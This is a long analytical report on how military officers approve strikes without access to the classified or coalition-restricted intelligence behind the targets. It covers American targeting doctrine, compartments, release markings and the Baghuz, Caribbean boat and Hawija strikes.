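# What officers approving strikes are not cleared to see: classification, coalition sharing limits and machine-generated targets

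## How a strike is approved and what evidence the approver is shown

Armed forces separate choosing a target from deciding to attack it. Intelligence staff and planners nominate a person, object or place as a target, and an approver with the necessary authority accepts or refuses the nomination. In American practice the approver is usually the commander of a joint force (one made up of several services) or a senior officer acting for the commander. In a coalition it can also be a red card holder, a national officer who can refuse their country's part in a strike. Approvers rely mostly on the target folder, the file that sets out what a target is, why the force may attack it and what harm to civilians to expect.

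Suppose a target folder describes a building as an "assessed headquarters" of an armed group. Analysts based this on intercepted phone calls and an informant's report. The officer who has to approve the strike is not allowed to read either, because only people admitted by name may see the calls and the ally that supplied the informant's report has not released it. The officer can see photographs of the building, a paragraph on what goes on inside and a note that the intelligence agencies agree, but cannot find out whether the informant has ever been inside or whether the calls could have come from the house next door.

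Two documents from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the approval procedure in detail. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the general doctrine for targeting by joint forces, and *Target Development Standards* (2016) specifies what a target folder must contain and who must check it. The Joint Chiefs replaced the doctrine in September 2024, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) lists a later version of the standards. The school still teaches the same sequence of nomination, vetting, validation and prioritization, so the outline holds, though deadlines and forms may have changed. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) covers the same subjects for the alliance. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, notes that the American standards do not govern lethal operations by the CIA.

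### Building the folder

American doctrine divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets and match weapons to them, the commander decides, units plan and carry out the attacks, and staff assess the results. The phases often overlap.

Most of the work with the underlying intelligence reports happens early in the process. Targeteers, the specialists who compile the target folder, first record the target's name, location and function. They then describe it in enough detail to distinguish it from its neighbours, explain what it does for the enemy and predict the effects of its loss. Weapons, aimpoints and an estimate of civilian harm normally come after the target has passed its legal review. Targeteers work from intelligence reports and imagery, but they also take much of their data from a national database of finished intelligence, so even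 they may start from another analyst's conclusion.

The folder contains little of this evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards include a sample folder for an invented firm, ABC Shipping Company, which moves arms for a terrorist group. The sample describes the firm's offices, its false cargo documents and the likely effect of disrupting its work. The entry for sources has space for a report's serial number, originator and date. Officers can use the number to look up the report if they have access to it. Otherwise, they learn only that it exists and who issued it. Targeteers must put drone video and other material without a serial number in the folder itself, so that the agencies reviewing the target can see everything that went into it.

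Each entry also has a confidence level, which the analyst must select by hand. If the analyst forgets, the database fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged", and a later reader cannot tell from the entry alone whether the analyst was unable to judge the information or forgot to select a level.

Secrecy affects what goes into the target folder. Target materials are classified at the highest level their sources require, but the Joint Chiefs also want them at the lowest proper level so that allies can use them. A targeteer who wants a folder that more people can read therefore has a reason to leave out the most sensitive details.

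### Vetting and validation

Vetting is the check on the facts. The joint force sends the folder to a standard group of four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and mapping) and the National Security Agency (intercepted communications). Their specialists can compare the folder with their own agency's reporting. Each agency then votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. The agencies routinely have ten working days to vet a batch of about 20 targets, or at most 48 hours if the force can justify an expedited request.

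The approver receives the agencies' votes and comments, but generally not the reporting behind them. In the sample record for the shipping company, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The geospatial agency concurs but asks the targeteers to relabel an "Unidentified Area" on one image as a recreation area and to list it among the risks to civilians.

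An agency asked to vote on a target abstains when it has no expertise or no intelligence on it, so a target folder can go to four agencies and come back with a judgement from only one. Agencies also vote on the basis of intelligence they produce, so an agency that concurs may be vouching for a claim that began in its own reports. An approver who sees only the word "concur" cannot tell whether this is the case. If an agency never answers, the standards bar staff from recording an abstention and require them to tell the commander or the commander's delegate that the vote is missing.

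Not every target goes through vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs let commanders skip it but warned that doing so could significantly increase their operational risk. The 2018 doctrine calls vetting optional because the agencies cannot examine every target. It reserves vetting for targets that the commander considers easy to mischaracterize or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy. The commander may attack even after a nonconcurring vote. NATO removed vetting from its doctrine in 2021 because it considers vetting a national responsibility, so an officer in an alliance headquarters depends on checks that member states make under their own rules.

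At validation, operations staff and a legal adviser consider whether, if the target is what the folder describes, the force may attack it and an attack would serve the commander's aims. They compare the folder with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how troops may use force. The adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, decides. U.S. Africa Command, which runs American military operations in most of Africa, describes an earlier legal review, at nomination, when military lawyers determine whether the person is a combatant.

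People at this step work mainly with conclusions. Under the standards, they check the target folder against rules, with no instruction to go back to the underlying reports. If a clinic has been misidentified as a headquarters, a legal opinion that would be sound for a headquarters does not help.

A target needs validation once for planning and again for attack, and it comes off the list when the intelligence on it is older than a limit set by the command.

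The validating officer may still learn something about the sources indirectly. An agency that would lose intelligence if the force destroyed a target can object, and the validating officer receives the objection. In a crisis, the assessment includes a classified description of the type of intelligence at stake and its value. The commander can use this to weigh the loss of a source against the benefit of the strike, but not to check whether the source was right.

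### Civilian harm, approval and assessment

Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians from a given weapon at a given aimpoint. They need to know what the neighbouring buildings are, and the vetting agencies supply part of that information. If no agency offers any, the folder carries a stock entry: "No Collateral Damage Considerations Submitted During IC Vetting" (IC is the intelligence community). This means that no agency commented, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a finding that no civilians live nearby. Information that the agencies do supply is accurate as of the day of vetting, which may be some time before the strike.

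The commander receives the estimate of expected harm as a level of risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding by numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds the regional command's threshold, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

Most of the detail in the target folders is gone by the time the joint force commander decides on a strike. Targeteers summarize the folders in briefs, planners build a plan from those briefs, and the commander normally hears a summary of the plan before approving, rejecting or amending a prioritized list of targets. Mission planners in the units that will carry out the attack should get more than the commander does, including detailed information on the target and the reasoning behind its nomination.

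This condensing is a response to workload and would happen even if no report were secret. A commander who doubts an entry can ask for the folder and then for the reports, and the legal duty to verify a target may be a reason to do so. Access rules matter when the staff have to reply that a report exists but the commander is not allowed to see it.

After the strike, analysts assess the physical damage, whether the target can still function, how the weapon performed, what collateral damage it caused and whether to attack again. They work from the folder, the mission reports and fresh intelligence, and pass their findings to the commander. They mainly judge whether the attack had the effect the planners wanted. The doctrine's list of outputs does not include rechecking whether the building was a headquarters, although the collateral damage assessment may reveal a mistake.

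### Strikes decided in minutes

Vetting alone can take two weeks for a planned target, but a target of opportunity, such as a missile launcher that appears on a road, may be gone within the hour. The Joint Chiefs prescribe a shorter sequence for targets of opportunity: find the target, fix its position, track it, decide how to engage it, engage, and assess. Validation still takes place at the fourth step. The standard of care is the same in principle, but staff may know less about the target, and they may treat it as fully developed once they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete nearly all of the sequence itself, with much less outside coordination and approval.

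In a crisis, forces may attack things that no targeteer has developed to the usual standard and no agency has vetted, but the 2016 standards require them to consult a standing list of sensitive entities first. U.S. Africa Command similarly distinguishes deliberate strikes, which go through a multi-step review, from defensive strikes, which are for when American or designated partner forces are in imminent danger.

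A faster decision does not always mean that the approver sees less evidence. For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs advise giving authority to the headquarters with the best information, which puts the decision close to the live video. In a planned strike, the approver may be several levels above anyone who has read the intelligence reports. But video can only show a man entering a house, while the belief that he is a commander may come from a report that the officer watching is not allowed to read.

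### Clearance, software and three reasons for not checking

A security clearance sets the highest level of classified material that a person may handle, which in the United States is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. To read particular information at or below that level, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning an assigned task that requires it. The Joint Targeting School admits students with a Secret clearance and keeps its course material at or below Secret and releasable to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. An officer can therefore train for targeting work in an operational headquarters without qualifying to read a Top Secret report. Even a Top Secret clearance may not be enough. Those who control a report can decide that an officer needs only its conclusion to approve a strike, and some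 reports carry further restrictions that no general clearance can satisfy.

A nomination can also be machine-generated, meaning that a program produces or ranks it by combining data from several sources, such as phone records, drone video and old reports on a district. The result might be a set of coordinates with a label and a score. The inputs keep their restrictions when a program combines them. An analyst's folder on the "assessed headquarters" might rest on two closed reports, whereas a program's result could depend on hundreds of records with different owners and rules. The folder's entry for sources, with its serial number, originator and date, suits a human author who can list what they have read.

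An approver may be unable to check the evidence for a strike because they lack permission to see it, lack time to read it, or have no way to understand how a program reached its result. These problems are easy to confuse because in each case the officer ends up taking someone's word, but they need different remedies. An officer with ninety seconds to decide may be entitled to read every report but have no time to open one. Another may have plenty of time and all of a program's inputs, and still be unable to follow how the program weighed them. The officer with the "assessed headquarters" has time and would understand the two reports, which other people have read, but lacks permission to see them. More time or a better explanation of the software would not change that. The following sections focus on lack of permission, and discuss haste and opaque software where they make it worse.

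## Secret compartments within one country's forces

A Top Secret clearance alone does not let an officer read the intercepted calls behind the "assessed headquarters". The calls belong to a compartment, a body of secret information that only people admitted by name may read. The two main kinds of compartment in the United States are sensitive compartmented information, which covers intelligence, and special access programmes, which mostly cover weapons, technology and operations.

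Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, is the basis for the American rules. The order requires anyone who reads classified information to have a clearance, a need to know and a signed non-disclosure agreement. A few department heads may add stricter controls where they judge these requirements too weak.

### Admission by name

Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that could reveal how an agency obtained it. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for handling it. Separate control systems cover intercepted communications, satellite imagery and human sources, and a person needs approval for each one. People may read this material only in accredited rooms and on approved networks. The main network, JWICS, is separate from SIPRNet, which carries Secret material. An officer working on SIPRNet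 can find a report's serial number in a target folder but be unable to open the report at that desk, even with permission to read it elsewhere in the building.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) defines a special access programme as a system of security measures stricter than those normally used for information at the same classification level. The department may use one when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary protection is not enough, or when a statute requires it. Some programmes admit people with only a Secret clearance but exclude most people with a Top Secret clearance. If a programme protected a new kind of sensor, for example, an officer approving a strike might receive a building's location without learning how it was found.

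Under the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), an officer can join a special access programme only if someone already inside it nominates them and explains why they need access. The department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) forbids people to nominate themselves. The candidate fills in a questionnaire, and security staff assess risks such as foreign ties. An official then decides whether the candidate has a need to know and will contribute to running or overseeing the programme. Successful candidates sign an agreement and attend a briefing on what the secrets are and how to protect them. They may later face random polygraph tests, and anyone who refuses one has their access suspended immediately.

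These rules make it hard for an approver to gain access to a programme just to check a claim. An officer deciding on a strike that relies on a programme's information could argue that the decision contributes to the programme, but would need someone already in the programme to make that case for them. Some programmes are also unacknowledged, meaning the department does not admit they exist, so the officer may not know there is anything to ask for.

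Access can depend on the post as well as the person. The department may set a quota for each organization and job, and it normally removes access from people who spend more than 180 days away from their home post unless they still need the information where they are going. The Joint Staff in Washington controls the only route for bringing a programme to the regional commands that run operations. The department lets low-level officials decide who gets access to programmes intended for wide use, but access to the most restricted group is decided by a central office or the programme's own manager, who may be far from the headquarters planning the strike.

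The department keeps a list of senior posts whose holders can see all of its programmes. The 2024 rules also encourage more sharing. Planners in the regional commands should learn of a protected capability as soon as it has a potential operational effect or is likely to have one within 36 months. A lawyer must review the capability in writing before a command can use it, but this review does not cover the targets that the capability helps to find.

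The 2024 documents replaced versions from 2010 and 2013. In January 2025 the Department of Defense issued the new security manual and amended *DoD Information Security Program* (2012), its general rules on classification. The Department of the Air Force's *Security Enterprise Governance* (2025), issued that July, implements the 2024 policy for the air and space forces.

### What a leak can cost

Compartments exist because a single disloyal or careless reader can expose a source. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with access to files on the agency's Soviet agents, began selling their names to the KGB in 1985. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994, and the CIA's inspector general reported that year that the Soviet authorities had executed at least nine of those agents. After the first losses, the CIA restricted knowledge of new Soviet cases to a much smaller group of officers.

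Ames had a clearance and a job that required many of the files he sold, so stricter limits on access would not have kept him from all of them. Such limits can reduce the number of sources one person can betray, and they leave investigators with fewer suspects afterwards. An officer who approves strikes might see reports from dozens of informants in a year. If that officer could read every original report, one stolen laptop or one recruitment by a foreign service could expose all of those informants.

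Removing the informant's name does not always protect the informant, because an enemy who sees a detailed account of a meeting between four people can infer that one of them is talking. If a commander learns that his calls are being intercepted, he can change phones that afternoon. The agency then loses the next month's calls, perhaps including one that would have revealed a family moving in next door. Protecting the method can therefore protect civilians in later strikes, even if it leaves an approver with less information for this one.

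Officials still make this case. In July 2026 President Trump said that one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a former official said that someone who did not care about the consequences could expose cyber tools, damage relations with foreign governments and get people killed.

### Secrecy without a good reason

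Several official bodies have concluded that American agencies classify too much. The Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan inquiry into government secrecy, reported in 1997 that a culture of secrecy was deeply entrenched in the executive branch. It wanted Congress to pass a law allowing officials to classify records only when they could demonstrate a need. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* pointed out in September 2026 that Congress has mostly left the matter alone. Apart from nuclear weapons information, classification still rests almost entirely on executive orders.

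The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security rules encouraged agencies to compartment information excessively, because officials risked punishment for sharing too much and gained little by sharing more. An analyst who compartments a report without good reason is unlikely to suffer for it, though an officer who has to approve a strike without the report might.

The scale of the problem is uncertain. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 decisions in 2017 to classify information for the first time and 49 million "derivative" decisions, in which someone reuses information that is already secret. There were more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The government's oversight office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Even good totals would not show how many of the reports kept from approvers deserved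 their restrictions. But with so much copying, an unnecessary restriction can spread through many documents.

Agencies also disagree about what is dangerous to release. The State Department may agree to declassify a document that the CIA insists on keeping secret. When Obama signed the 2009 order, the Federation of American Scientists counted more than 2,000 classification guides in use across the agencies and hoped a mandatory review would remove many obsolete instructions.

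Pentagon officials have accepted part of the criticism. In ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD’s Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*, Plumb, then the department's senior official for space policy, said that a new memo had replaced rules dating back 20 years. He said that moving anything from a special access programme down to Top Secret was of "massive value to the warfighter". The department now requires an annual review of whether each programme still needs its protection. The people who run a programme are best placed to judge this, but they also have the least to gain from opening it.

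### Baghuz, 18 March 2019

In March 2019 the last Islamic State fighters in Syria were trapped in a camp at Baghuz, beside the Euphrates, with thousands of women and children. According to U.S. Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, the fighters attacked the surrounding Syrian Democratic Forces, a militia allied with the United States, at about 4 a.m. on 18 March. About six hours later, militia members at a position under heavy fire asked for air support. An American F-15E dropped a bomb on a group of people near the river bank, then two more on people who had survived the first.

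Task Force 9, a classified American special operations unit, ordered the 2019 strike in Syria. The New York Times revealed this in November 2021 in an investigation that The Irish Times also published under the title *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*. The task force directed ground operations in Syria and sometimes did not tell even its military partners what it was doing.

American staff at the regional air operations centre in Qatar were watching live high-definition drone video of the same river bank. They could see a crowd of women and children but did not know that the task force was about to bomb it, and two officers blamed the unit's secrecy for this. When the first bomb fell, an analyst asked on the centre's chat system who had dropped it.

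The officer who gave the order was watching video from a different drone, which had only a standard-definition camera, and saw no civilians. In a statement that Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* reproduces with critical notes, Central Command confirms that the task force did not know about the better drone and so did not have its video. The militia had reported the area clear of civilians, and Central Command says the nearest American special forces could see none either.

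The approver did not know the high-definition video existed, and the people watching it did not know that anyone was about to need it. No security officer refused to show it to the approver. A formal right of access would have helped little without some way for each side to learn what the other was doing.

Strikes in self-defence could also bypass much of the usual review by lawyers and analysts. An Air Force officer who examined the task force's strikes found that by late 2018 it was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of them. Accounts differ on whether that claim was justified at Baghuz. Three people who watched the high-definition recording told the Times that they saw two or three men with rifles near the crowd and no fighting. Central Command says the bombs killed at least 16 fighters who were attacking the militia.

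They also disagree about the dead. In 2021 Central Command acknowledged about 80 deaths and counted 16 fighters and four civilians among them. It could not say whether the other 60 or so were civilians, because the video showed several armed women and at least one armed child. It thought most of the dead were probably combatants, but that very likely more than four were civilians.

After the strike, Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the Qatar centre, told the squadron and drone crew to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime. The unit that had ordered the strike made the only immediate assessment and found the strike lawful. Korsak complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in August 2019. Gene Tate, an evaluator there, said his team considered the allegation "extremely credible" but could not find the video from the task force's own drone. An opinion that a violation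 might have occurred appeared in one copy of the casualty report but not in the copy from Central Command. The inspector general's office later cut every mention of Baghuz from a wider report. Korsak eventually wrote to a Senate committee and told its staff that he would need secure communications to discuss much of the evidence.

After the Times published its account, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered General Michael Garrett to conduct a new review. With a committee of 20, Garrett examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. His findings, in U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), contradict the newspaper's account on the main points. Garrett concluded that the ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that there were no civilians in the strike areas, had acted reasonably on what he knew and had not broken the law of war. He found missed deadlines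 and poor reporting at several levels of command, but no evidence that anyone had meant to hide the strike. He also agreed with the decision to close the complaint to the inspector general as unsubstantiated.

Garrett did accept that the commander lacked some existing information and "relied on data that was not fully accurate" through no fault of his own. The summary does not explain what was wrong with the data or why the commander lacked the rest. Because the full review is still classified, Center for Civilians in Conflict's *CIVIC Asks Pentagon to Release Full Findings of Probe* (2022) calls for its release, and Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* criticizes the two-page summary for giving outsiders little to test. Austin endorsed Garrett's recommendations in the Department of Defense's *Timely and Thorough Assessments of Reported Civilian Harm Incidents*, while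 conceding that delays can make a lawful strike look unlawful.

Restricted access probably contributed to the error at Baghuz. If the centre in Qatar had known about the strike, someone watching the crowd could have objected. The military's earlier investigation recommended that special operations strike teams use high-definition video in similar cases and coordinate with any coalition surveillance aircraft in the area. Central Command says it adopted both measures, and Just Security argues that they must therefore have been feasible before the strike. The link to secrecy is less certain, because it rests on officers whom the newspaper did not name, and ordinary confusion during a long battle could also have kept the strike team and the centre from communicating.

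Secrecy also helped to hide the error by keeping the evidence among a small number of people and letting the task force assess itself. But it was not the only cause, because officials in several headquarters were cleared to read the file and did not act on it. Central Command told the Times that the command in Baghdad had never reviewed or closed the case, and blamed "an administrative oversight" for its own failure to follow up. As a result, the deaths never appeared in the Pentagon's reports to Congress.

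### The boat strikes from September 2025

Since 2 September 2025, American forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the Trump administration says carry drugs. The administration claims to be in an armed conflict with "designated terrorist organizations" that smuggle drugs. The public record of who could see which information about the campaign covers members of Congress but includes almost nothing about the officers who approved the strikes.

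Pentagon officials briefed members of the House Armed Services Committee in late October 2025, when the strikes had killed more than 60 people. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended, said in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* that the officials admitted they did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. She said they told her they needed only to show a connection to one of the listed organizations or an affiliate, and that they could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because the evidence would be insufficient.

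Jacobs and other officials suspected that the administration had failed to prosecute survivors because it was protecting its sources. One unnamed official said that for anyone below the leader of a cartel, "you're not burning your sources". According to The Intercept, the official was referring to compartmented intelligence from informants and intercepted communications that was integral to the attacks. This is evidence that such intelligence plays a part in the strikes. But those who linked it to the failure to prosecute survivors were guessing from outside the decision, and weak evidence against the survivors would explain the failure just as well.

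There is better evidence that the administration withheld information from Congress. It briefed a group of Republican senators on its legal reasoning without inviting Democrats, according to Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. After he protested, a select group of lawmakers saw the Justice Department's classified legal opinion and the list of organizations in a restricted setting, two officials said. Jacobs had seen neither, although she sat on the subcommittee responsible for intelligence and special operations.

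Military lawyers were due to attend the House briefing, but the administration withdrew them at the last moment. Seth Moulton, another Democrat on the committee, complained that they were the people who could have explained the legal case. Their withdrawal is not evidence that anyone kept intelligence from them, and none of the officials The Intercept quoted said anyone had.

No public evidence shows that restricted access has caused or hidden a mistaken boat strike, or that an approver lacked a report that would have stopped an attack. A mistake could still have gone unnoticed, because people outside the government cannot compare the intelligence on a boat with what it was carrying. But if the Pentagon does not know who was on board, giving more people access to the compartments would not provide that information.

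Much of the legal criticism would stand even if the secret intelligence about the boats' cargo were excellent. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Intercept that the United States is not in an armed conflict with the cartels, so the people on the boats are civilians even if they are smuggling drugs. Experts in PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) considered a second strike on the survivors of a first to be a crime.

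*Trump Admin Kills 6 in Boat Strike* (Zhang, 2026) reported six more deaths from the boat strikes at the start of December 2026. The administration had refused, on national security grounds, to publish its legal justification for the strikes, but ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported in September that it might have to. Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, the Democrat about to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to investigate the campaign. Department of Defense rules let the committee's chair see even "waived" special access programmes, which are closed to most of its members. There is no public evidence that the boat strikes belong to one.

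## Limits on sharing intelligence with coalition partners

The informant's report on the "assessed headquarters" is harder for the officer to get access to than the intercepted calls. The officer's own government owns the intercepts, so someone in it could admit the officer to the compartment. But the informant works for an ally, so nobody in the officer's government, however senior, is supposed to show the report to a new reader without the ally's permission, which the ally can refuse without giving a reason.

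In a coalition, officers approving strikes may be unable to see the intelligence behind almost every target. About a dozen countries flew strikes in the air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but the United States and its closest allies supplied most of the intelligence. Officers from the other countries could not check the targets they were deciding whether their pilots should bomb. Two of those strikes, at Hawija in 2015 and Mosul in 2016, are unusually well documented because the Dutch government ordered investigations into both.

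### Originator control

Originator control is the rule that whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides who else may receive it. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an American agency can normally pass on another agency's secrets without asking, as long as the recipient has a clearance and a need to know. An agency that wants to keep control marks its report ORCON, for "originator controlled". Anyone who wants to forward that report, or copy a sentence from it into a target folder with a wider readership, has to ask the agency for permission.

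Governments are stricter with each other's intelligence than with their own. Under the third-party rule, a country that receives a report from an ally does not pass it to another country unless the ally agrees. If Jordan tells the United States about a warehouse in Iraq, the Americans should not show Jordan's report to a Dutch officer without Jordan's consent, even if Dutch aircraft are about to bomb the warehouse.

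The intelligence service that supplied a report usually knows best what it could reveal about its source. A sentence about a fertilizer delivery may look harmless to an American analyst, but the service that supplied it knows that only one driver could have seen the delivery.

Countries that supply intelligence also want a say in what happens to the people they report on. After the attacks of September 2001, the Canadian police gave American agencies inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, without the usual written conditions on its use. In 2002 American officials sent Arar to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian commission of inquiry concluded in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on this information when they decided to send him there.

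However, the official in an ally's capital who decides whether to release a report can see the danger to the informant, but may never learn that a foreign officer wants the report to decide whether to bomb a building. Asking also takes time, and the answer would probably come too late for a strike on a missile launcher that will be gone within the hour.

### Release markings

A release marking shows which countries may see a document and is separate from the document's classification level. A Dutch general cleared for Top Secret material still cannot read an American report that is only Secret if it carries the marking NOFORN, "not releasable to foreign nationals". The marking REL TO, followed by country codes, opens a report to the listed countries. A report marked "REL TO USA, GBR" is open to the British but not to the Canadians. The code FVEY covers the Five Eyes countries.

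Each paragraph of a classified American document has its own marking, and the whole document takes the strictest of them. If a target folder has nineteen paragraphs that the Dutch may read and one marked NOFORN, the Dutch cannot have the folder until someone prepares a version without that paragraph. Writers can make this easier by putting a tear line in a report. The version below the line omits sources and methods and may go to a wider readership.

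A foreign disclosure officer can approve a version of a document for release to other countries. But someone has to ask for that version, and foreign officers barred from seeing the original by its marking may not know that it exists.

### The Five Eyes boundary in Qatar

The coalition ran its air campaign from the regional air operations centre in Qatar. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an independent commission that the Dutch government set up to investigate the Hawija strike, reports that the centre had one intelligence cell where all the coalition countries could meet, another for the Five Eyes and a third for Americans only. Even British and Australian officers could not enter the third.

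The same groups also used separate computer networks. The United States has networks of its own, shares one with the rest of the Five Eyes, and sets up others for wider coalitions. Someone must clear a document for release before it can move from one network to another. At the start of the campaign, the coalition offered the Netherlands two posts in the divisions that planned the air war and wrote the daily flight orders. The Dutch left both empty because their officers would not have had access to certain systems.

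Some of the obstacles were technical rather than a matter of secrecy. For the first weeks, the Dutch detachment at an air base in Jordan had no secure link to Qatar able to carry the information it needed, so the American unit on the same base supplied the detachment's orders on paper. The Dutch had secure telephone and email by January 2015 but still could not send images securely between Jordan and Qatar.

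The Dutch accepted these limits as a condition of taking part. Their senior representative at U.S. Central Command told the commission that he had agreed not to criticize or question any intelligence he was shown. If the Americans said a photograph came from the French, or a report came from special forces on the ground, he took their word for it. He also remembered an agreement that every target needed at least three separate sources, one more than he thought the Netherlands required. This was a sensible safeguard, but an officer who cannot identify the sources cannot tell whether two of the three are repeating the same informant.

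By the spring of 2015 the Americans had relaxed the rules a little for the Dutch officers in Qatar. One Dutch officer recalled that the Americans sometimes suggested he read something in a corner, or that he could tell from their faces what they thought of a target. The Dutch could also see unblurred versions of images that the Americans otherwise blurred, but only for missions that Dutch aircraft might fly. These favours depended on the officers' personal relations with their American colleagues.

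The deputy chief of the Dutch armed forces told the commission that his country treated its own sources the same way and never gave anyone access to everything. He said a small country receives a great deal from its larger partners but can never be sure it has received everything.

### The red card holder

A country that lends aircraft to a coalition keeps control over what they attack. Its red card holder checks a proposed attack against the law of war and the country's own rules of engagement, and can accept it, refuse it or ask for changes, such as a different time of day.

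When a red card holder refuses an attack, the refusal stops only their own country's part in it. The coalition can give the target to another country, so a holder who thinks the intelligence is wrong cannot protect the people in the building by refusing.

In the Dutch case, the formal red card holder was the commander of the detachment in Jordan. He delegated the task to officers in Qatar, one at first and two from May 2015. Both were pilots. They could approve attacks that planners expected to damage buildings without killing civilians. For anything above that level, they had to refuse or consult the commander, who could refer the question to The Hague.

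According to the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, the red card holders got only a limited view of Five Eyes material, and only in the fourth of the six targeting phases, when the coalition chose a country to carry out the attack. By then American analysts had identified the target, the American agencies had vetted it and planners had chosen the weapons. The Dutch officers could still refuse, but they had little time to question months of work, and most of the people who had done it were in other buildings or in the United States.

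The Dutch red card holders also had no lawyer or intelligence specialist beside them. The defence ministry had wanted its legal adviser in Qatar but put the post in Jordan because of the Five Eyes restrictions. The adviser therefore helped to write reports after missions and had no part in choosing targets. The Americans partly lifted the restriction on coalition lawyers in February 2015. The ministry decided in May to move the post to Qatar, and the new adviser started at the end of June, almost four weeks after the Hawija strike. Ministers later told parliament that the red card holder had consulted the legal adviser before accepting the strike, but the commission found that this had not happened.

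The red card holders rejected some attacks. After consulting The Hague, they refused to attack a chlorine gas plant because planners expected the attack to kill civilians. In May 2015 the Dutch rejected another target when additional video showed civilians nearby. In both cases, they could see the reason for refusing in the planners' estimate or in the video. It would have been much harder for two pilots to raise doubts about whether an informant was reliable or whether analysts had watched a building for long enough.

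### Hawija, 2–3 June 2015

Islamic State had held the Iraqi town of Hawija since June 2014. In December, American intelligence located warehouses in the town's industrial zone where the group seemed to be building car bombs. Analysts at an air force base in Virginia compiled the target folder from four reports whose sources are still secret. A Pentagon office that specialized in homemade bombs added that the buildings suited this work because vehicles could drive straight through them.

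The evidence that the warehouses were a military target was fairly strong, but the evidence about what was inside them and who lived nearby was weaker. Between December and April, the agencies looked at 13 sets of images and saw activity at the site in only three. The coalition's papers recorded about six detections of homemade explosives, each based on a few minutes of observation, and gave no estimate of the quantity. The commission could not establish how long anyone had watched the surrounding streets. People lived as well as worked in the industrial zone, and families who had fled fighting elsewhere were sheltering in some of its buildings.

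The first plan used five 500-pound bombs. Planners calculated that it could kill civilians, which the coalition's rules for the operation did not allow, so they changed it to one 500-pound bomb and five smaller precision bombs. The estimate fell to one civilian death by day (the site's guard) and none at night. Only the United States and the Netherlands had the smaller bombs, and the Americans were probably busy using theirs in Syria.

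A coalition working group discussed the target on 28 May. The next day a coordination board validated it, and three hours later Lieutenant General James Terry, the American commander of the operation, approved it and asked for an attack as soon as possible. The request reached the Dutch on 31 May. The red card holders objected to the planned time of 9 p.m., when people would be outdoors to escape the heat. The American planner resisted because the change meant rearranging a tanker aircraft, but then moved the attack to just before midnight.

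The two F-16s released their bombs at two minutes past midnight. The heaviest one failed to explode. The first of the smaller bombs set off far more explosives than anyone had expected. The blast destroyed most of the industrial zone and part of a residential district, and killed at least 70 civilians.

### The CIA's remark about the neighbourhood

During vetting, the CIA confirmed from four human sources that the warehouses were a car bomb factory. It also noted that the residential neighbourhood next to them created a risk of collateral damage. The Dutch red card holders never saw this remark. One told the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija that he had understood there were no houses within a few hundred metres. The other knew of a mosque and expected worshippers to walk home through the zone, which was one reason for moving the attack to midnight. The papers for the coordination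 board listed only the warehouses to the east and west as possible collateral damage.

American investigators quoted the remark in their report on the strike, but the copy that the Dutch defence ministry received in January 2016 had the passage blacked out because it was Five Eyes information, even though the Dutch had dropped the bombs. The ministry first read the passage in another version of the report, which the Americans later released under their freedom of information law.

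Dutch newspapers and campaign groups called the remark a CIA warning and asked whether the Americans had deliberately withheld it from the Netherlands. The commission does not think they did. The rules also kept this kind of vetting material from other coalition partners, and the CIA had fully accepted the warehouses as a military target. Airwars and PAX, two organizations that document civilian harm, wrote in 2021 that American planners had doubts about the strike, but the commission found no sign of this in the American investigations.

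The planners had the agencies' information when they replaced the heavy bombs with lighter ones. The commission inferred that the CIA's remark had probably played some part in the change, but found no document that settled the question.

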